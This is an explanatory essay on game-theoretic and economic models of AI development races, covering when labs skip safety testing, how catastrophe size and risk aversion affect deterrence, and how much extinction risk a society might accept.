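The labs still finish in under six years with a research share of only 0.06%, because their compute keeps doubling. By month 69, each lab has almost 3,000 times the compute it started with, so 0.06% of it is more than the lab's entire original stock.

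Much of the safety gain depends on being able to wait that long. If the common rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the lowest-risk outcome that also suited the labs would take 30 months and carry a 47% risk. The rule also maximises only the labs' combined stake. It leaves out the harm a disaster would do to the public and the benefit customers would get from earlier progress.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

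Moving from a race to a common rule lowers the risk from 75% to 6%. Gan asks how much of this reduction comes from ending the contest for the prize and how much from making each lab account for the danger it imposes on the others.

If the contest ends first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. This removes 63 of the 69 percentage points, or about 91% of the gap. If each lab first starts counting all the danger it adds, while still competing for the prize, the risk falls to 33%. Ending the contest then removes another 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

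The order matters because each problem makes the other worse, so none of the three percentages is the single correct share of the blame. A racing lab's minimum is three times its private gain from a month's speed, because the lab counts only a third of the danger. The contest raises that private gain from 0.25% to 2.75%, which raises the minimum from 0.75% to 8.3%. Ignoring the danger to other labs therefore increases the minimum far more when a lab has a lot to gain from speed.

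Gan also varied the number of labs and the strength of the contest:

| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

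The 95% figure is the maximum because the other 5% always goes to safety research. Doubling the strength of the contest raises the risk by only six points because the labs soon reach this limit. Halving the strength of the contest lowers the risk by 26 points.

### Whether more labs make the race worse

In these calculations, adding a lab doesn't change the total danger if the research share stays the same. But each lab then accounts for a smaller part of that danger and can take the prize from one more rival, so it races harder.

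Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion, that recklessness is greatest with just two players. In that model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest, but the least careful player sets the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Restraint is therefore a public good that puts whoever provides it at a disadvantage. With more players, a small loosening is less likely to change who wins, but it still puts the player's own survival at risk.

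The two results conflict less than they appear to. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, however many labs there are. The incentive to race then has the same mathematical form as Polborn's. It is strongest with two labs if the prize is worth less than what a losing lab keeps by surviving. In Gan's calculation, the prize is worth three times that amount, and the incentive is strongest with three labs. Total risk still rose with every added lab, up to the five Gan tried, because more systems could fail.

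*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose on average from reaching artificial general intelligence. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

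### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the model's 75% risk and 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by a group of AI forecasters. The group described itself as "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and offered the figures "for the sake of example". Gan also took from the proposals the number of labs and an estimate that regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, and used this to work out how much a month of delay improves safety.

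The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan chose the strength of the contest that would make labs race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs valued the future as assumed, knew the risk was 75%, and had no other reason to hurry. It can't show that real labs race because of the prize.

If labs believed that racing carried a risk below about 12%, impatience and disregard for the other labs would be enough for them to devote more than 50% of compute to research, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but the contest may still matter less than the main result suggests.

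Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% risk, which a common rule for all the labs lowers to about 4%. Ending the contest accounts for 69% of the gap between these figures if it happens first, 20% if it happens second, and 44% on average. At this level of risk, most of the gap on average comes from each lab ignoring the danger to the others.

Safety effort is fixed in the model because serving customers earns a lab nothing there, so a lab that could choose would move all its customer compute into safety. When Gan instead required every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the labs raised their research share to the maximum, 75%. The risk fell only from 75% to about 54% because faster research cancelled part of the benefit.

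The model fails if a takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes the labs settle on 50% research. The same total danger falls within fewer months, so hurrying through them avoids more of it and delay is worth less. When Gan left the contest at its original strength in these cases, the labs put the maximum 95% into research. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

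The order of the three minimum values holds despite all of this because it follows from the algebra. The minimum is higher when labs decide separately than under a common rule, and a contest raises it further. Labs with a higher minimum also move faster if delay is worth more at higher speeds. The contest's large role is less certain. When Gan changed one assumption at a time, ending the contest first closed between 69% and 96% of the gap, but the contest's average share fell below half when the risk was 25%.

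Each lab in the model also keeps the same research share throughout, so it can't respond when a rival changes speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their pace continuously and that both face a shared disaster if either moves too far ahead of safety progress. Racing is the only equilibrium when the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' earnings along the way are low. When these are high, the firms hold back. In between, either can happen, so labs that share a danger may be able to avoid a race.

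Gan's contest also gives a rough idea of how long a test must take before skipping it is worthwhile. In the two-lab example, with a prize of 100, skipping is worthwhile once it gives a lab just over a 51% chance of winning. At a contest strength of 0.075, a three-week head start gives about a 51.3% chance, so a lab would gain almost nothing by skipping a three-week test. If testing took more than about ten weeks, skipping would be worthwhile however large the prize was. If the contest were twice as decisive, that threshold would be about five weeks.

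## Whether a worse catastrophe deters a racing developer

In a disaster, a lab could lose far more than the prize. Its industry might collapse, a war might follow, or the people who run the lab might die along with everyone else. It seems obvious that a lab would take more care the more it could lose.

A lab decides whether to skip safety testing by comparing what happens if it tests with what happens if it skips. A possible disaster deters it from skipping only in proportion to how much skipping raises the total probability of disaster. If skipping adds one percentage point, a loss of 1,000 counts as only 10 against it. If the disaster is equally likely either way, the loss doesn't affect the decision. Researchers who model AI races disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would slow a race, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much skipping raises that probability.

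### Shared harm in the two-lab example

Suppose that a disaster costs each lab an amount *h*, whichever lab causes it, on top of the lost prize. The total risk depends on what both labs do:

- Both test: 2%
- One tests and the other skips: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 2% = 8.4%
- Both skip: 10%

A lab that skips testing raises the total risk by 6.4 points (from 2% to 8.4%) if its rival tests, but by only 1.6 points (from 8.4% to 10%) if its rival also skips. The second increase is smaller because a lab that tests against a rival that skips wins only 20% of races, and its testing lowers the risk only in those.

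Subtracting each lab's share of the expected harm from the earlier payoffs gives:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | 46 − 0.02*h* | 16.6 − 0.084*h* |
| **Lab skips** | 72 − 0.084*h* | 45 − 0.10*h* |

Against a rival that tests, skipping gains a lab 26 and costs it 0.064*h*, so testing is the best reply once *h* passes 26/0.064, or about 406. Against a rival that skips, skipping gains the lab 28.4 and costs it only 0.016*h*, so testing becomes the best reply only when *h* passes 1,775. The game therefore changes twice as the harm grows:

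- **Below about 406**, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and each lab skips whatever the other does.
- **Between 406 and 1,775**, it is a stag hunt. Each lab tests if it expects the other to test, and skips if it expects the other to skip.
- **Above 1,775**, each lab tests whatever the other does.

| Shared harm | Both test | Lab skips, rival tests | Lab tests, rival skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
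| 0 | 46 | 72 | 16.6 | 45 |
| 200 | 42 | 55.2 | −0.2 | 25 |
| 500 | 36 | 30 | −25.4 | −5 |
| 2,000 | 6 | −96 | −151.4 | −155 |

A worse disaster can deter these labs from skipping tests, but only if it is very bad. With a prize of 100, testing by both labs is stable only once the harm to each reaches four times the prize, and skipping by both remains stable until the harm is nearly 18 times the prize. A bigger prize raises both thresholds. With a prize of 1,000, the thresholds are about 3,640 and 16,060, so a harm of 2,000, which guarantees testing when the prize is 100, would leave the labs in a prisoner's dilemma.

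Much of the problem comes from sharing the harm. If only the lab that caused the disaster suffered it, the two thresholds would be about 371 and 617, which leaves the lower one almost unchanged but cuts the upper one by about two-thirds. When its rival skips testing, a lab that also skips wins more often, so it causes some disasters that the rival would otherwise have caused. If the harm is shared, the lab would have suffered from those disasters anyway, so they don't count against skipping.

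### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates, which means putting less into reducing the risks.

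The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the country at baseline still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict. Each country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
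| **Baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Against a rival at baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better odds and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is the larger number, baseline development by both countries is also an equilibrium, and both prefer it. With the odds and prize of the two-lab example (*A* = 100, *B* = 0, *x* = 0.2), the threshold is *c* = 30, for example a 10% chance of losing 300.

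If the rival is already accelerating, a country gets 50 − *c* by accelerating too and 20 − *c* by staying at baseline. Accelerating is better by 30, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to bring about the whole cost, so a country that holds back alone prevents none of it. In the two-lab example, this would correspond to the 1.6 points shrinking to zero and the upper threshold of 1,775 disappearing. They list this assumption among the model's limitations and note that the strategies could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

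The paper also lets the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. A country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival ever does. Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and that the countries' earnings before then are the same whatever they choose. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for one round. The head start is worth 30 only if AGI arrives in that round, so the country gains 3 on average. But both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives, so the country that broke the agreement brings the full cost *c* on itself. Under the paper's condition, restraint now holds whenever *c* is above 3 instead of 30.

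The same harm now deters ten times as well because the country's choice determines what its rival does later. This increase is smaller if AGI is likely to arrive soon, since the rival then has little time to respond. It is also smaller if accelerating raises the country's earnings before AGI arrives.

### How likely a disaster must be before a state holds back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. They borrow two premises from those who want the United States to race for it. One is that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

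They argue from these premises that racing is dangerous for the state that does it. A nuclear-armed rival that saw itself losing might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's military could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. Such a military advantage would probably require a very sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the makers kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to overturn democracy at home.

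Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two payoffs the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.)

They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that both states would prefer not to build superintelligence if there were a "non-negligible" chance of any of the three dangers. Whether a small chance is enough to deter them depends on how the loss from a disaster compares with the gain from winning.

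Suppose that a state gains *W* if it builds the technology first and keeps control of it. If the builder loses control, every state loses *D*. This happens with probability *P*, whoever builds it. If nobody builds it, nobody gains or loses anything. When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD* and holding back is worth 0. The state therefore holds back if *PD* is greater than (1 − *P*)*W*, which means that

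*P* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the state holds back only when the risk is above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A small risk can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but only when the disaster is many times worse than winning is good.

The premise about survival supports Katzke and Futerman's argument. A state that mainly wants to survive has little to gain from building the technology if no rival is building it, so its *W* is small. A leader who wanted to dominate other countries, or who expected the technology to bring great wealth, would accept a much higher risk.

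The fear of losing the race doesn't appear in the threshold at all, because a state whose rival holds back has nobody to lose to. It matters as soon as the rival builds. Let *L* be what a state loses if its rival wins safely, and suppose that two builders have equal chances. The state then compares:

- Holding back: −(1 − *P*)*L* − *PD*
- Building: (1 − *P*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *PD*

The expected loss from a disaster, *PD*, is the same whether or not the developer builds, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the choice, just as in RAND's model when the rival accelerates. Building is better by (1 − *P*)(*W* + *L*)/2, which is positive at any risk below 100%.

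Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could lead a state to build something it fears. In the example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese military dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it builds, because the chance of the worst outcome is 10% if it builds and 20% if it holds back. It would hold back only if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. A worse loss of control wouldn't change this as long as the state judged defeat to be equally bad.

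### Why the harm cancels when the rival is sure to go ahead

Tan takes the case in which the rival goes ahead as the normal one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers that are close to deploying AGI, each deciding whether to deploy first. The one that deploys pays a cost *I*. It collects the prize *W* if the system is safe, and both developers lose *D* if it isn't. Tan allows for the follower to receive a share of the prize but expects that share to be close to zero. If it is zero, and *P* is again the probability of disaster, the payoffs are:

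- Deploying first: (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD* − *I*
- Waiting while the rival deploys: −*PD*

A developer prefers to deploy first if the first line is greater than the second. The term *PD* is in both lines and cancels, which leaves

*W* > *I*/(1 − *P*).

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It doesn't depend on *D*, so a developer at the threshold deploys just as readily when the disaster would be ten times worse.

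A developer with nobody to beat would ask only whether deploying was worth more than doing nothing. For that, the first line has to be greater than zero, which requires

*W* > (*I* + *PD*)/(1 − *P*).

This is Tan's survival threshold, and it rises with *D*. If the prize lies between the two thresholds, the developer deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

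Take a prize of 100, a 10% risk and a deployment cost of 9. The preemption threshold is 9/0.9 = 10, and the other figures depend on the harm:

| Harm to each developer | Value of deploying first | Value of waiting | Advantage of deploying | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 10 |
| 500 | 31 | −50 | 81 | 65.6 |
| 1,000 | −19 | −100 | 81 | 121.1 |
| 10,000 | −919 | −1,000 | 81 | 1,121.1 |

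When the harm is 1,000, the prize of 100 is below the survival threshold. The developer expects to lose 19 by deploying but still deploys, because it would lose 100 by waiting.

The gap between the two thresholds is *PD*/(1 − *P*), so it widens as the harm grows. Tan correctly describes this as higher catastrophic risk enlarging the range in which developers deploy at a loss. Developers still deploy at exactly the same prizes as before, but more of those deployments are now at a loss, so a worse disaster doesn't cause more deployment.

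The result also applies only to the size of the disaster, not its probability. If the risk rises from 10% to 50%, the preemption threshold rises from 10 to 18, because a developer can collect the prize only if its system is safe. So even in Tan's model, a more likely disaster deters a developer a little. Both thresholds are too low for the two developers together, because a disaster does them a combined harm of 2*D*. If the harm to each is 1,000, they would do best to wait until the prize was above 232.

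Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first usually survives because its enemy fears retaliation. Waiting is therefore worth about 0 instead of −*PD*, so the loss from a war doesn't cancel out of the comparison, and the threshold for attacking rises with the destruction a war would cause. This threshold has the same formula as the survival threshold, and the two situations differ only in what happens to the side that waits.

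Tan expects that even a serious accident (a "warning shot") would do little to slow the race. Developers might conclude that *D* was larger than they had thought, but *D* doesn't affect when they deploy. The accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

Tan, who had read RAND's report, attributes their different conclusions to timing. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins, when each side can still decide whether to cooperate. Tan models a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. The algebra supports this explanation. The harm in RAND's model also cancels out once the rival accelerates, and the harm in Tan's would count in full if the rival were sure to hold back. The models differ in what they assume the rival will do, and neither can show what real developers would do.

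### When waiting changes the rival's behaviour or the risk

Tan's cancellation holds only if a determined rival deploys a system exactly as dangerous as the developer's. In general, the harm that counts against deploying is *D* multiplied by the difference between the risk if the developer deploys and the risk if it waits. The next table keeps the prize at 100, the cost at 9 and the developer's own risk at 10%, and varies what happens if it waits. The table ignores any chance of the developer winning later, which would make waiting more attractive.

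| If the developer waits | Risk of disaster | Developer prefers to wait if the harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an equally dangerous system | 10% | No amount is enough |
| The rival deploys after a tenth more safety research | 7.9% | About 3,900 |
| The rival has an even chance of deploying an equally dangerous system | 5% | 1,620 |
| The rival deploys a tested system | 2% | About 1,010 |
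| Nobody deploys | 0% | 810 |

The second row uses Tan's assumption that each extra month of safety research cuts the risk by a constant proportion. If 20 months of research have brought the risk down to 10%, another two months bring it to 7.9%. If the rival is two months behind, a developer that steps aside makes the first deployment a little safer, and a large enough disaster would give it a reason to do so. Tan compares the two payoffs at a single moment, which leaves this effect out.

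The cancellation also fails when a developer believes its rival is more dangerous than itself. Tan shows that such a developer has more reason to deploy first as the harm grows.

A rival may also respond to what a developer does. In the two-lab example, suppose that one lab chooses first and the other sees that choice before making its own. If the harm is 1,000, the game is a stag hunt, so the second lab's best reply is to copy the first. The first lab is therefore choosing between both labs testing, worth 26 to each, and both skipping, worth −55 to each, so it tests. Its choice now changes the total risk by 8 percentage points instead of 1.6, and any harm above about 406 is enough to make both labs test.

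Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build this kind of response into a full model in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Further development raises a firm's profits but also the rate of disasters, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Only developing the technology is dangerous, not using it, so the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

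A firm whose rival has stopped weighs how fast further development would raise its profits against how likely it would be to end them. Beyond some level of technology, the danger outweighs the gain, and the firm prefers to stop too. A firm that reaches this level while its rival is still active can expect the rival to see it stop, make the same comparison and stop as well. Stopping therefore removes all the remaining danger, including the part that would come from the rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past this level.

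In this model, a greater danger restrains the race. In one of the paper's examples, further development raises the profits of two firms that are level with each other at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. The firms can go no further than the point where the rate of disaster, which grows over time, also reaches 0.8. If the rate of disaster starts at 0.2, this takes about 3.5 units, and if it starts at 0.4, about 1.7. Doubling the initial danger therefore halves how far the firms can go. This result depends on the firms quickly detecting a stop. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium.

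Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down and speed up again, and finds the same three ranges as in the two-lab example. The cutoffs depend on three numbers: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them; and *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The paper summarises the danger as the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing rate does. Restraint is an equilibrium if this constant rate is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium if it is above (1 − *g*)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

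Above the upper cutoff, the leading firm would slow down even if its rival were certain to keep racing. Tan's developer never waits when facing such a rival. The results differ because danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on how far the most advanced firm has gone beyond what is safe. A leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up, and if the danger is great enough, that short period of safety is worth more than the lead. At a rate of 0.9, just below the cutoff, a leader in one of the paper's examples does only about 1.5% worse by slowing down than by racing.

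Both papers count only the firms' own lost profits as harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society.

### Staying in a race that everyone expects to lose

Tan's developers deploy at an expected loss, and the labs in the two-lab example can do the same. If both labs skip testing, each expects 45 − 0.10*h*, which is negative once *h* passes 450. At a harm of 500, each expects to lose 5. Each lab still stays in the race, because dropping out while its rival kept skipping would be worse. It would give up any chance of the prize and still face a 10% chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 50.

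Yet if both labs tested, each would expect to gain 36, and at this level of harm neither would then want to skip testing. They lose money because each expects the other to skip.

Dropping out could also change what the rival does. With no one to race, a rival seeking a prize of 100 would test, which would lower the risk to 2%. At a harm of 500, the lab that left would then expect to lose 10, which is still worse than the 5 it would expect to lose by staying. But above a harm of about 563, leaving is better than staying in a race in which both labs skip testing. At a harm of 1,000, the lab expects to lose 55 if it stays and 20 if it leaves. A lab that assumed its rival would skip testing either way would stay, because it would overlook the reduction in risk from leaving.

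With more labs, one departure makes less difference because the remaining labs still compete with each other. Each lab's chance of winning also shrinks, while its exposure to a disaster stays the same. Suppose the harm is 200 and every lab skips testing. With four labs, each expects a gain of 2.5 (90/4 − 20), but with five, each expects a loss of 2 (90/5 − 20). A lab that left would still be exposed to the disaster and would expect to lose 20, so all five stay in the race.

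This is a simple version of the critical number of firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In that model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms then still expect to gain from reaching AGI, but raises that chance when there are more. The lone developer's calculation suggests why more resources can reduce the risk. A firm that expects to gain from its system has that gain to protect, so it puts some of any new money into safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous, although it would make a crowded race safer.

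Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer pace. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, rivals in the model respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. Such a firm has good reason to care how bad a disaster would be, because its restraint lowers the risk from all the firms.

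## Whether a large prize justifies a large risk

For the risk-neutral developers in the earlier examples, a big enough prize justifies almost any risk, even a high risk of killing everyone. But this holds only if the value of a prize grows in proportion to its size. A racing developer must also assume that whoever finishes first will keep the prize.

### Why a hundred times the money isn't worth a hundred times as much

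In economics, utility means how good an outcome is for a person. Most economists assume that the marginal utility of consumption diminishes, meaning that each extra dollar a person spends adds less utility than the one before. Relative risk aversion measures how fast this added utility falls as consumption rises. At a level of 2, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the utility of the next dollar by about 2%.

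Suppose that a person's present life has a utility of 6 and a disaster would leave them dead, with a utility of 0. If there is no disaster, the prize multiplies their consumption by *c*. Three possible formulas for their utility are:

- 5 + *c*, with no risk aversion, so every extra dollar counts equally
- 6 + ln *c*, known as logarithmic utility, with a relative risk aversion of 1, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount
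- 7 − 1/*c*, with a relative risk aversion of 2, so every doubling adds half as much as the one before

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the new utility is more than the current utility of 6. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold gain raises utility to 8.3, so the person accepts a risk of death of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

| Gain in consumption | No risk aversion | Logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
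|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 60% | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 94% | 43% | 14% |
| Millionfold | over 99.99% | 70% | 14% |

Under the third formula, utility can never reach 7 however rich the person becomes, so no prize justifies a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With a relative risk aversion of 3, the limit is below 8%.

### Jones's estimates

The starting value of 6 comes from the economist Charles Jones, who asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Estimates of what Americans would pay to reduce their risk of dying suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000. They each consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

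In the paper's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than 10%/1% = 10 years' consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the limit falls from 10 to 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never start. Jones made up both annual risks to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

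In a second model, society takes the risk once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk society should accept for different benefits.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
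| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% is about half the 14% limit in the simpler example because people would eventually grow richer even without AI, so they gain less from the gamble.

Longer life can justify a larger risk because bounded utility limits how good a year can be but not the number of years. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts later years, so this counts as a rise from 50 years to about 67. A 25% risk of losing everything would bring the expected total back to 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about that size.

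These results assume that nobody minds extinction more than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, as Jones notes, and would accept less risk.

A prize that justifies building a dangerous system doesn't necessarily justify skipping its safety tests. Even if society would accept a 5% risk, it should pay for a cheap test that could lower the risk to 1%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated the value of such reductions. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In simulations with risks between 0 and 2%, the best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations.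 The best level was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

### The two-lab race when lives are at stake

Risk aversion can also change the two-lab example. Suppose that a disaster would kill the people who run the two labs, that their present lives have a utility of 6, and that winning safely adds *G*. The cost of testing is small enough to ignore here.

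If the rival tests, skipping tests raises a lab's chance of winning safely from 49% to 72%, but also raises the risk of death from 2% to 8.4%. Skipping is worthwhile only if the added expected gain, 0.23*G*, is more than the added expected loss, 0.064 × 6, so *G* must be above about 1.7. With logarithmic utility, *G* is high enough if winning would multiply consumption by more than 5.3. With a relative risk aversion of 2, *G* can never exceed 1, so the lab tests however large the prize is.

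If the rival skips testing, a developer's own testing would prevent few disasters, so *G* needs to be only about 0.38 for skipping to be the better choice. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a 61% rise in consumption is enough to reach that value. Bounded utility therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Risk aversion makes much difference only if the people in charge believe that a disaster would kill them. If the worst outcome is losing the race, the lab gets either the prize or nothing, and skipping safety testing gives it the better chance of the prize.

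### Bostrom's argument for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extinction, centres the case for superintelligence on longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

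Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. Under the paper's formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die before they could benefit. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months.

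Some of Bostrom's models also include risk aversion about years of life. They use a level of only 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. In the simplest version, this makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then being ready to pause briefly before releasing it, because safety researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. The paper therefore doesn't support skipping tests at the last stage. He also notes that competition limits how long a leading developer can pause alone.

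The calculation counts only the lifespans and well-being of people already alive. Häggström's reply, *Full speed ahead!*, objects mainly that the calculation leaves out future generations and ignores what living people want. Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Concern for the future can greatly lower the acceptable risk. Suppose that a person values humanity's survival as much as 10,000 more years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The gamble is then worth taking only if the chance of survival times 11,400 exceeds 10,040. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 12%.

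Readers raised further objections in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Some pointed out that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If that outcome had a utility of −6, as bad as present life is good, the 14% limit in the earlier example would fall to about 8%. Others said that medical research might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer.

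Bostrom also said in the discussion that counting only existing people was not necessarily the right approach, but that governments come closer to doing that than to counting all possible future people equally. This is a fair description of much public policy, but it doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to human extinction, and the 97% figure requires that indifference.

### What founders, shareholders and the public would accept

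If founders had the same preferences as everyone else, wealth would make them more cautious. With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes ten times the average has a utility of 6.9 out of a possible 7. No amount of money would persuade that person to accept more than a 1.4% risk of death, whereas someone who consumes half the average would accept up to 29%.

Founders may still take larger risks because they want fame or influence, or because they expect a rival to build the technology anyway. They may also be less risk-averse, as Jones suggests in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

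A diversified shareholder, with small stakes in many companies, can be nearly risk-neutral about each one. If a disaster would destroy only one lab, such a shareholder may want that lab to take risks that could ruin its founder. But a shareholder with equal stakes in both labs gains nothing when one takes the prize from the other. In the two-lab example, the labs are worth 92 together if both test, 90 if both skip and 88.6 if only one tests, so this shareholder wants both to test. Diversification also gives no protection against a disaster that destroys the whole economy or kills the shareholder.

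The public shares the danger but receives only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues show that a lone firm is as cautious as society would want only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it receives. If customers gain three times as much as the firm makes in profit, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it pays less, it will release products that society would consider too dangerous.

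Members of the public would also disagree with each other. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. A young person in good health has reason to wait for a safer system.

### Whether to maximise expected value when there is only one chance

People often justify maximising expected value on the grounds that gains and losses average out over many gambles, as a company that makes hundreds of small, independent investments can expect. If a single gamble kills everyone, no later ones can make up for the loss.

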